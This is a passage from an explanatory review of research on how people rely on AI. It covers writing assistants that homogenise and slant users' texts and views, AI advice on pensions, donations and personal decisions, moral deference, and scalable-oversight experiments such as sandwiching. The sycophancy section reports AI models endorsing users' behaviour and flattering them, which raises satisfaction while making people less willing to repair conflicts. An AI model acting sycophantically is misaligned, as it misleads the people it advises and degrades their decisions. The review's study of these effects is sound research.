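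Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, randomly assigned 60 Indian and 58 American writers to work with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking for leave from work. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means the most similar. A program that predicted the writer's country from the email was right 82.9% of the time without AI and 60% with it.

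Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other to see which group's style had shifted. Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unassisted style more than Americans moved towards the Indians' (standardised effects of 0.22 and 0.12). One unassisted essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted one ended with "happiness and warmth". The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No Indian writer without AI chose sushi, but it appeared in three essays written with AI.

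Both effects are small. The average of 0.48 comes from 2,784 pairs of texts by only 53 people, so treating the pairs as independent overstates the certainty, as it did with Devin's lines of code. The three sushi essays may also have come from people who love sushi, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the people with AI would have written without it. Indian writers modified suggestions in slightly more of their texts than Americans did, but they also took more of their text from the AI (53% against 42%), so their editing was not a sign of resistance.

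### Suggestions slanted to one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed it to argue that social media is good for some participants and that it is bad for others. People who received suggestions were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the side the model had been instructed to argue.

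Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted texts written in less than 160 seconds by 0.38, and texts written in four to six minutes by 0.20. But convenience doesn't explain why the assistants also changed people's opinions. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. More than half of the people whose views the assistant contradicted still agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

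These assistants were far more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be, so the experiment shows that suggestions can influence people but not how much they usually do. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, describes two similar experiments with 2,582 people, whose opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The content of the arguments is therefore probably not the only cause.

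### Judging suggestions instead of forming ideas

The process of writing with suggestions may explain the rest. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote with a slanted GPT-3 assistant and then described their thoughts while watching a replay of the session. Writers usually begin by searching their memory for something to say. In this study, a suggestion appeared whenever they paused for a second or two, often while they were thinking. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

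The writers asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, not what they thought, and this was an easy test to pass. One had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers then added their own experiences to support the suggested point, which made it feel like theirs. Those who disagreed sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so their topic still came from the assistant. Most felt in full control because they could reject or change anything, but they could not choose which ideas they saw.

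Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People with an assistant took an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in the words they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

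Part of this link runs from the writer's text to the suggestions, since an assistant that continues a sentence about addiction will naturally suggest more about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it showed that people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. The suggestions may have less influence in other settings, because this assistant was unusually slanted and interrupted writers unusually often. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a finished text, for example, has already formed the ideas.

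### When writers approve the AI's version

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested that situation by collecting each writer's own text first. In mid-2025, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on three political proposals each. For every proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three then-current models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers were asked to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

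Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were small. They preferred the AI's paragraph in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

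Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main analysis left out AI paragraphs that the writers liked less than their own. Readers still saw the same writers differently on all 29 measures. The table compares some of these changes with writers' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how comfortable they would be with AI having that effect.

| How the text or writer seemed with AI | Change in readers' ratings (out of 100) | Writers' comfort with the change |
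|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and less angry (−3.7), and readers took them to be better educated and richer.

A change in how readers see a writer can make their impression more accurate. For example, someone with firm views may write hesitantly, and a more confident paragraph would represent them better. Röttger and colleagues therefore compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. This finding matters more than the size of any single change because it suggests that the AI did more than help people express themselves.

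The changes were smaller when the model had more input. Across the 20 measures scored from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement rating, 6.0 when it improved the writer's paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote that paragraph.

In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no detectable effect on how often people edited or preferred the AI text. In another follow-up, Röttger and colleagues told the models to preserve the writer's stance, which did not clearly help. They then had software choose, from several AI drafts, the one predicted to stay closest to the stance of the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Readers who see a writer as more extreme also tend to see the writer as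 clearer and more confident, so in reducing the exaggeration, which writers disliked, the software also reduced the apparent clarity and confidence that they liked.

The changes can affect readers' actions and opinions. In a game with real money, 802 readers entrusted AI-assisted writers with 1.56 pence more, out of 20, than unassisted writers. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved the opinions of 7,996 other readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted paragraphs did. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to the distortion, but the AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so comparison with a weak paragraph could produce the same pattern.

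The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. People might edit more carefully if the text were going to an employer or their local newspaper.

### Measuring anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a first version on the final one, so that the result stays closer to the draft than the person's own work would have been. With an own draft for comparison, researchers could measure it in the same way as weight of advice:

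anchoring = (final text − own draft) / (AI draft − own draft)

Each term is a text's position on some scale of meaning. As before, 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Suppose Farah writes her own letter first, and readers rate its support for closing the street at 40 out of 100. She then reads the AI's draft, which scores 80, and sends a letter that scores 70. Anchoring is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75.

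The result depends on the scale. If readers instead rate how personal the letters are, Farah's own draft might score 90, the AI's 10 and the final letter 80. Anchoring is then (80 − 90)/(10 − 90) = 0.125. Both figures are correct, because Farah adopted most of the AI's position but kept her story about her father. Reporting only one scale can make her look either dependent or independent, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, based on the letter's purpose.

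Researchers can compare texts without choosing a single quality to measure by using embeddings, the lists of numbers that Small and colleagues used to compare hospital summaries. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used them to study 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them, and the researchers gave three LLMs the same essays and comments. The LLMs' revisions moved further from the originals than the students' did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

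An embedding responds to vocabulary and style as well as argument, so distance alone doesn't prove that the meaning changed. An embedding can also miss a small change in wording that matters. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. The grammar correction reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps".

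The formula also ignores changes the students would have made without AI. If Farah would have moved from 40 to 50 by thinking again, the AI's draft accounts for only 20 points of the 30-point change. A second group that revises without AI would show how much people usually change their drafts on their own.

Even a well-measured shift in opinion may be good. Farah might read in the AI's draft that drivers with disabilities could still use the street. If she checks the plan, finds that this is true and changes her mind, she has learned something. Someone who never checked could get the same score of 0.75. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking for reasons and checking whether they are true, and by asking again a week later without the draft on the screen.

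Another way to test a slanted draft's influence is to ask whether a draft against the closure would have moved Farah just as far the other way. If so, her final view depends on which draft she happened to see. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, assistants slanted in opposite directions had roughly equal effects on opinion. That does not prove that people responded irrationally, because each assistant may have offered sound arguments, which reasonably carry some weight. But a person who hears only one side's sound arguments can still end up with a badly supported view.

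### Whether a writer's approval is enough

If a writer reads an AI paragraph and says "that is what I think", there is a good case for calling the reliance appropriate. Writers know their own opinions better than anyone else does, whereas someone who approves of a career move can be wrong about how it will turn out. A writer's own draft also has no special authority, since it may be tired or clumsy, and people often discover what they think when they see it well put. The British writers saw both versions and usually chose the AI's. Rejecting that choice would mean telling them that the worse-written paragraph is the one that truly expresses their views.

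However, approval may show only that the writer found nothing to object to. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted sentences they would not have thought of, as long as they broadly agreed with them. People whose assistants favored opposite sides also submitted opposite arguments, and some of them would probably have approved the other side's text if they had seen it first. If a person would approve either of two conflicting texts, their approval is poor evidence of what they think.

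The British writers also disliked the idea of seeming more extreme but approved texts that had this effect. They may have accepted it in exchange for a clearer paragraph, which would be reasonable. That would explain why the warnings failed, but they may also have failed because being told that AI tends to exaggerate does not help a writer see where a particular paragraph does so. To test these explanations, researchers could show writers how readers had rated both of their paragraphs and then ask them to choose again. Writers who kept the AI version would be accepting the effect knowingly, while those who switched would show that they had misjudged the text when they first approved it.

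A text can also mislead readers even when its writer approves of it. A council that wants to know how strongly residents feel will get the wrong impression if their letters exaggerate, even if every resident is happy with the wording. A writer's approval therefore seems necessary for appropriate reliance on a text that states the writer's opinion. It is sufficient only if the writer knows how the text will come across and readers don't need a more accurate picture than the text gives.

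### Texts that grow alike

An AI can change every writer's text without making the texts more alike, and it can make them more alike without changing the average. Suppose four residents write to the council, and readers rate their support for the closure from 0 to 100:

| | Four letters | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 60 |
| AI adds 10 points to each | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60 | 60 |
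| AI moves each halfway to 50 | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50 | 30 |

A study that reports only the average would find no effect in the last row, even though every letter changed and the range of opinion halved. Each resident might consider the change small and the new wording better. The council would still see less disagreement than there is, even if no resident relied too much on the AI.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI both raised the average confidence that readers saw in writers and reduced the standard deviation between writers from 24.1 to 20.5 points. Writers who had seemed least confident gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed confident gained less than 3. Hesitant writers may welcome this, but readers lose a way of telling who is sure.

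Texts can converge on different points in different tasks. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who let the AI write much of the text were neutral nearly 70% more often, whereas the British writers came across as more extreme. This may be because the models in the British study usually started from a stated opinion. The 70% figure is also uncertain because participants chose how much to use the AI, and those without a firm view may have left more of the writing to it.

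AI suggestions can help each writer while making writing as a whole less varied. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which raters judged stories written with ideas from AI to be more creative, but the stories also resembled one another more. It notes that most such studies cover single sessions, which do not show whether a whole community's language is changing. Language also changes without AI, so to measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how the community would have written without it. Texts from before ChatGPT show only how the community wrote at the start.

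## Advice on personal and moral decisions

Suppose Grace works for an insurance company and is thinking of resigning to look for work at a charity. She has £18,000 in savings, spends £2,000 a month, and leads a team that is about to start its busiest season. She asks an AI, which advises her to resign now. Its advice has several parts:

| What the AI tells Grace | What would settle it |
|---|---|
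| She must give one month's notice | Her contract, which requires three |
| Her savings will last a year | Arithmetic: £18,000 / £2,000 = 9 months |
| She will find a new job within six months | Later events |
| Interesting work is worth a lower salary | What she wants from her life |
| She has no duty to stay for the busy season | A moral judgement |

The notice period and the savings can be scored like the statements in the charity's grant application. If Grace resigns believing her money will last a year, she has overrelied on the AI, even if she finds a job within a week.

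Other financial advice is harder to score. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, the economist Taha Choukhmane found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending recommended in standard economic models. But the article also reports that the AI handled sudden losses of income badly, for example by telling people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even when they had savings. Whether a cut is too sharp depends partly on how much someone minds the risk of running out of money, so this judgement is not purely arithmetic.

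### Whether people follow AI advice

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. They were then randomly assigned to see either an aggressive portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one recommended by GPT-4o, and could revise their own. Both models had used the same table of products. Participants' bonuses depended on how their final portfolios performed in a simulation.

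No portfolio is simply correct, because people differ in how much risk they will accept for a higher return. Choi and colleagues therefore measured how much of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's choices:

pass-through = difference between the groups' final portfolios / difference between the recommendations

The study found a pass-through of 37% across all eleven products (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). At that rate, if one AI recommended putting £30,000 into shares and another recommended £20,000, the first group would end up with £3,700 more in shares on average. About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested amount. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

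People who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with more risk and a higher expected return, but no detectable improvement in return relative to risk. Two similar employees could therefore face different risks in retirement if they asked different models. Everyone in a group saw the same portfolio, so it could not reflect anyone's own attitude to risk. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times, its most common portfolio came up only 16 times. Participants also had poor reasons for resisting the recommendation. About 27% believed that their original portfolio beat it on both return and risk, but this was true of only 3%.

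AI advice had no detectable effect in a study of charitable giving reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

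| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations could be due to chance. The AI may still have affected donations. The reported statistics imply a confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more with AI advice than with no advice, and a fall of £10 would be a third of the average gift.

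*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The share was lower for careers (64.8%) than for health (73.0%), but stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice.

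Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance to the stakes. Such reliance would fall short of the standard that people should check advice in proportion to the stakes, but the study did not record whether people checked the advice before acting on it. Some may have followed high-stakes advice only after asking a doctor or a friend.

### Why the results differ

The three studies measured different things:

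| Study | What counted as following advice | Likely strength of earlier views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | Changing a portfolio | Weak, because the products were unfamiliar | 37% pass-through |
| Donations | Giving up more or less of a possible prize | Strong, because people know how generous they want to be | No detectable effect |
| Personal problems | Saying later that one had followed the advice | Unknown | 75.6% said they had |

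People can say they followed advice without giving anything up, and the statement may be true even if the advice changed nothing. If Grace had already decided to resign, she could truthfully report following the AI. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice from a chat about hobbies, so people seem to say yes easily. Donating costs money, although a participant in a lottery will probably never have to pay.

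People's earlier views probably matter too. The amount people first planned to donate strongly predicted the amount they gave, whereas few employees have a firm opinion about how to divide a pension among eleven products.

The donation study also suggests a simpler explanation, that the AI mostly agreed with people. In 87% of conversations it affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Advice that adapts to a person's view can do little to change it. The pension recommendations, by contrast, stayed the same whatever the participant had chosen.

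These explanations are untested, because the studies also differed in country, model and task. An experiment could separate them by randomly advising people for or against their first choice and varying how much real money the choice would cost them. The quality of the reasons given for the advice may also matter. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

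### Why satisfaction can mislead

Grace might judge the advice by how helpful it feels, and AI does well by that measure. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked the replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But they were only predicting that benefit, since nobody in the study followed the advice. People also rate AI highly on moral questions. In a study described in Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, people found LLMs' answers more trustworthy than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the New York Times ethics columnist.

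Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much, can raise such ratings while making the advice worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged against the writer in every case, but eleven AI models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are an unusually harsh comparison because they like to argue. However, Cheng and colleagues report that the result held with other human judges. The advisers in the donation study, who were ordinary participants, also affirmed people much less often than the AI did.

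Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On 7-point scales, those whose behaviour the AI endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's responses as better and trusted it more. In two related experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes, and endorsement had an even larger effect on how right they felt. Telling them the reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect.

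If Grace is thinking of resigning after a quarrel with her manager, a sycophantic AI could make her surer that she was right and less willing to talk to the manager. She would probably still rate the conversation highly, so anyone judging the advice by a satisfaction survey would think it was good.

The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one.

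In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, rated its conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice than users of a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7) and no more intellectually humble. Another 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

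Developers can reduce sycophancy. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical just by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". But companies that train their models on users' ratings have little reason to reduce sycophancy if most users prefer agreement.

### Standards for a personal decision

Well-being at follow-up is an obvious alternative to satisfaction, because people usually want advice that makes their lives better. In the UK trial, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but two to three weeks later the groups no longer differed. This is evidence against a large average benefit from one conversation about a problem. The advice may still have been useful, because the trial had no group that went without a conversation, and some problems take longer than three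 weeks to solve. Grace, for example, has three months' notice to work, so she would still be in her old job when surveyed after three weeks.

Even a later survey could not show what her life would have been like if she had stayed. About 6% to 8% of people in each group of the trial, including the control group, who had talked about hobbies, developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold. Without the control group, the AI's advice might have seemed to cause these symptoms. Some people also have good reasons to choose a less happy life, such as caring for a sick parent.

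A researcher who judges reliance by its outcome could instead ask whether Grace reached her goals, which might be to do work she finds worthwhile, keep paying her rent and be home by six. This reflects her priorities better than a general well-being score does. She should write the goals down before she talks to the AI, since otherwise it may suggest goals that its advice can easily meet. She may still find after a year that she cares less about getting home early than she expected, and it would be unfair to count her as having failed because she learned something about herself. Luck also affects whether she reaches her goals, as it did with the grant application.

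Grace's decision can be judged, without depending on luck, by whether she still endorses it after hearing the opposing case. Before she resigns, a friend or a separate AI would give her the strongest case for staying, including the correct notice period and the nine months of savings. If she changes her mind, her first decision rested on hearing only one side.

Researchers could test this by varying the order across many people. Suppose everyone hears both cases before choosing, but 100 people hear the case for leaving a job first and another 100 hear the case for staying first. If 60 people in one group and 45 in the other decide to leave, the order probably determined the choice of about 15 people in every 100. As with pass-through, this calculation doesn't require knowing which choice was right.

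Endorsement can also be too easy to achieve. Stubborn people endorse whatever they have already decided, and a sycophantic AI can make people more stubborn. In the donation study, people mostly kept their first choice, but the data cannot show whether they had thought about it or disliked changing their minds. As with AI-written text, approval is weak evidence if the person would have approved the opposite just as readily.

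Finally, a researcher could ask whether Grace reasoned for herself. With the AI conversation closed, she would explain why she is resigning and what would change her mind. The researcher could then ask whether she would still resign if her savings covered only three months, or if nobody could take over her team. Someone who had merely adopted the AI's conclusion would struggle to answer. Grace can meet this standard using the AI's arguments if she now understands them and can apply them. But she might still decide badly, because she could reason carefully from a mistaken belief about her contract.

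The standards can conflict. Grace might understand her reasons, hear the case for staying and resign, only for her new employer to close four months later. Her well-being and her goals would both suffer, although her decision was sound. A study of advice should therefore report the decision and its result separately. The most practical measure of the decision is probably whether the person still endorses it after hearing the opposing case, provided that someone checks the facts first.

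### What is wrong with moral deference

None of this settles whether Grace may simply accept the AI's view that she has no duty to her team. Most people will believe it is raining because someone says so. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick, 2024) reports that some philosophers think it is bad to believe that eating meat is wrong just because someone says so.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Depending on the moral app seems wrong, or at least less than ideal, even though depending on a map app seems reasonable. In Howell's sense, a person defers when their belief continues to rest on someone else's belief, so someone who asks for advice, sees the reasons and accepts them is not deferring.

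Howell finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. It seems harmless for Grace to defer about a fact that matters morally, such as whether her colleagues could cope without her. It would be somewhat more troubling for her to ask how her existing values of loyalty and honesty apply to her case, and most troubling for her to ask whether loyalty matters at all and adopt whatever answer she receives.

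One explanation for the unease is that it is hard to tell who is a moral expert. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* makes a related suggestion, that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. Howell responds to the worry about expertise by arguing that relying on the app would still seem wrong if everyone knew it was reliable. He also imagines a person with amnesia who learns that they used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for them to readopt the belief for that reason alone, even though they have no particular reason to distrust their former self.

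*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) attributes the problem to a lack of understanding. A person who is told only that an act is wrong may know that it is wrong without grasping why. Someone with moral understanding can explain the reason in their own words and apply it to similar cases. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change merely because someone said it was right does the right thing, but the action has no moral worth.

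Howell's objection uses two invented characters. Ursula reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it, but cannot explain why. Urkel can explain and apply any moral theory, but has no moral intuitions and gets his basic judgements from the app. Ursula seems more admirable, although only Urkel has the abilities that Hills describes. Howell concludes that deference is a problem of character. A generous person wants to give, as well as believing they should, and is glad to have given. A belief adopted from the app may remain disconnected from the person's feelings, motives and other beliefs.

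Hills answers that a belief from any source can be isolated in this way. People can "just see" that helping the needy is right and still not care much about it. Accepting someone's word might also be a first step towards a better character, with the feelings and reasons coming later.

Others think that critics of deference overstate its defects. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable but denies that this makes it better to ignore reliable testimony. Hills herself allows that trusting such testimony is sometimes acceptable, though less than ideal. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the listener works with the speaker instead of simply deferring.

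The strongest defence of deference concerns the people a decision affects. Enoch (2014) defends deference in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*. *Moral Deference* summarises the argument as follows. People ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they are sometimes obliged to defer to a moral expert. Suppose Grace would judge seven in ten cases like this one correctly, and an adviser nine in ten. By deferring, she cuts her risk of wronging her team from 30% to 10%. If she insists on working it out alone for the satisfaction of understanding, her colleagues bear the extra risk.

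This argument seems right about what to do in such a case and is compatible with most of what the critics say. Howell, for instance, accepts that the act may be the best one available and places the defect in the person who defers. But the argument works only if the adviser is better, which is the hardest thing to establish about an AI.

### When deferring on values could be appropriate

The case for deference is strongest when people know of a specific weakness in their own judgement. Hills takes an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. Jones argues that he should accept the word of women who see it where he cannot. Peter already holds the relevant value and has evidence that others apply it better. If Grace knows that she always puts her employer's needs above her own, she has a similar reason to give weight to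 an adviser who says that she has done enough.

Deference can also be justified when waiting would harm someone, but Grace can take a week to think. If she does defer, she should treat the answer as provisional and look for the reasons afterwards, especially if the decision is hard to reverse.

No adviser can be an expert on whether interesting work is worth a lower salary to Grace, because the answer depends on what she cares about. An adviser can still tell her how people who made a similar move felt about it later. That is a factual question, and she can reasonably defer on it if the evidence is good.

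To rely on the AI about her duty to her team, Grace would need some evidence that it judges such questions well. Howell suggests that people can test an adviser on moral questions where they are confident of the answer, then rely on it for harder ones. Grace could try this, though an AI that handles clear cases well might still fail on hard ones. High ratings from other users would not be enough, since people also rate sycophantic answers highly.

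In the donation study, the AI's recommendation also depended on the conversation. The model gave away the whole prize when asked directly, but suggested giving a little over a third of it, on average, when it advised people who wanted to keep most of the money. A person who defers to such an adviser may partly be deferring to their own first inclination. Grace could check for this by starting a new conversation, describing the situation as her manager would, and asking whether the employee ought to stay until the busy season ends. If the AI agrees with whoever is asking, its verdict gives her no reason to change her view, though its arguments may still be worth considering.

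## Judging answers that the user cannot check

Suppose Hugo, who runs a bakery, asks an AI whether he may cancel a contract because his supplier delivered the flour two days late. The AI says he may and cites a rule about late delivery. A contract lawyer could answer this question, unlike Grace's question about what she owes her team, but Hugo cannot tell whether the rule covers his contract or whether the AI has overlooked an exception.

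A researcher who knows the answer can still score Hugo's reliance using the four outcomes from the yes-or-no experiments. But Hugo has to judge the answer by indirect signs, such as whether the AI contradicts itself or whether a website supports part of what it says. Experiments with people in his position measure how well such signs work.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Many of these experiments come from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't fully judge unaided. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't recognise a mistake, training may reward answers that only look right.

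To test such a method, researchers need an AI that knows more than its supervisors and someone who can judge whether the supervision worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks that the AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the AI without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any expert, but the experts can still identify their mistakes. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

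Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first such experiment, in a simplified form. Answer keys replaced experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which was too little time to read the story.

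| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The figures for people cover only eight participants, because the researchers left out one person in each group who did far better unaided than the rest.

People working with the AI scored higher than the AI did alone and higher than they did unaided, which suggests that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. For the exam questions, a reanalysis of the data by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, points to a less encouraging explanation. Participants who exchanged more than one turn with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple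 strategy of answering when they knew the answer and copying the AI when they didn't.

That strategy can produce high scores. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 40 + 15 = 55. An AI that gets 60% of every kind of question right scores 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the AI on the other 60, they score 40 + 36 = 76 without evaluating any of the AI's answers. A newer AI that also knows those 40 answers would score 76 alone, so the person would no longer improve the score.

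### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for questions on which people still do better than the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI, were factually accurate. The researchers used existing labels from more skilled raters as ground truth.

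The researchers also built an AI rater. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the human majority decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest gave about 30 more right answers and raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

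This division of labour works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, as it did fairly well here. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they report the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. They counted a form of assistance as causing overreliance if raters who had it did worse than unaided raters on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences.

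| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| The verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
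| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |

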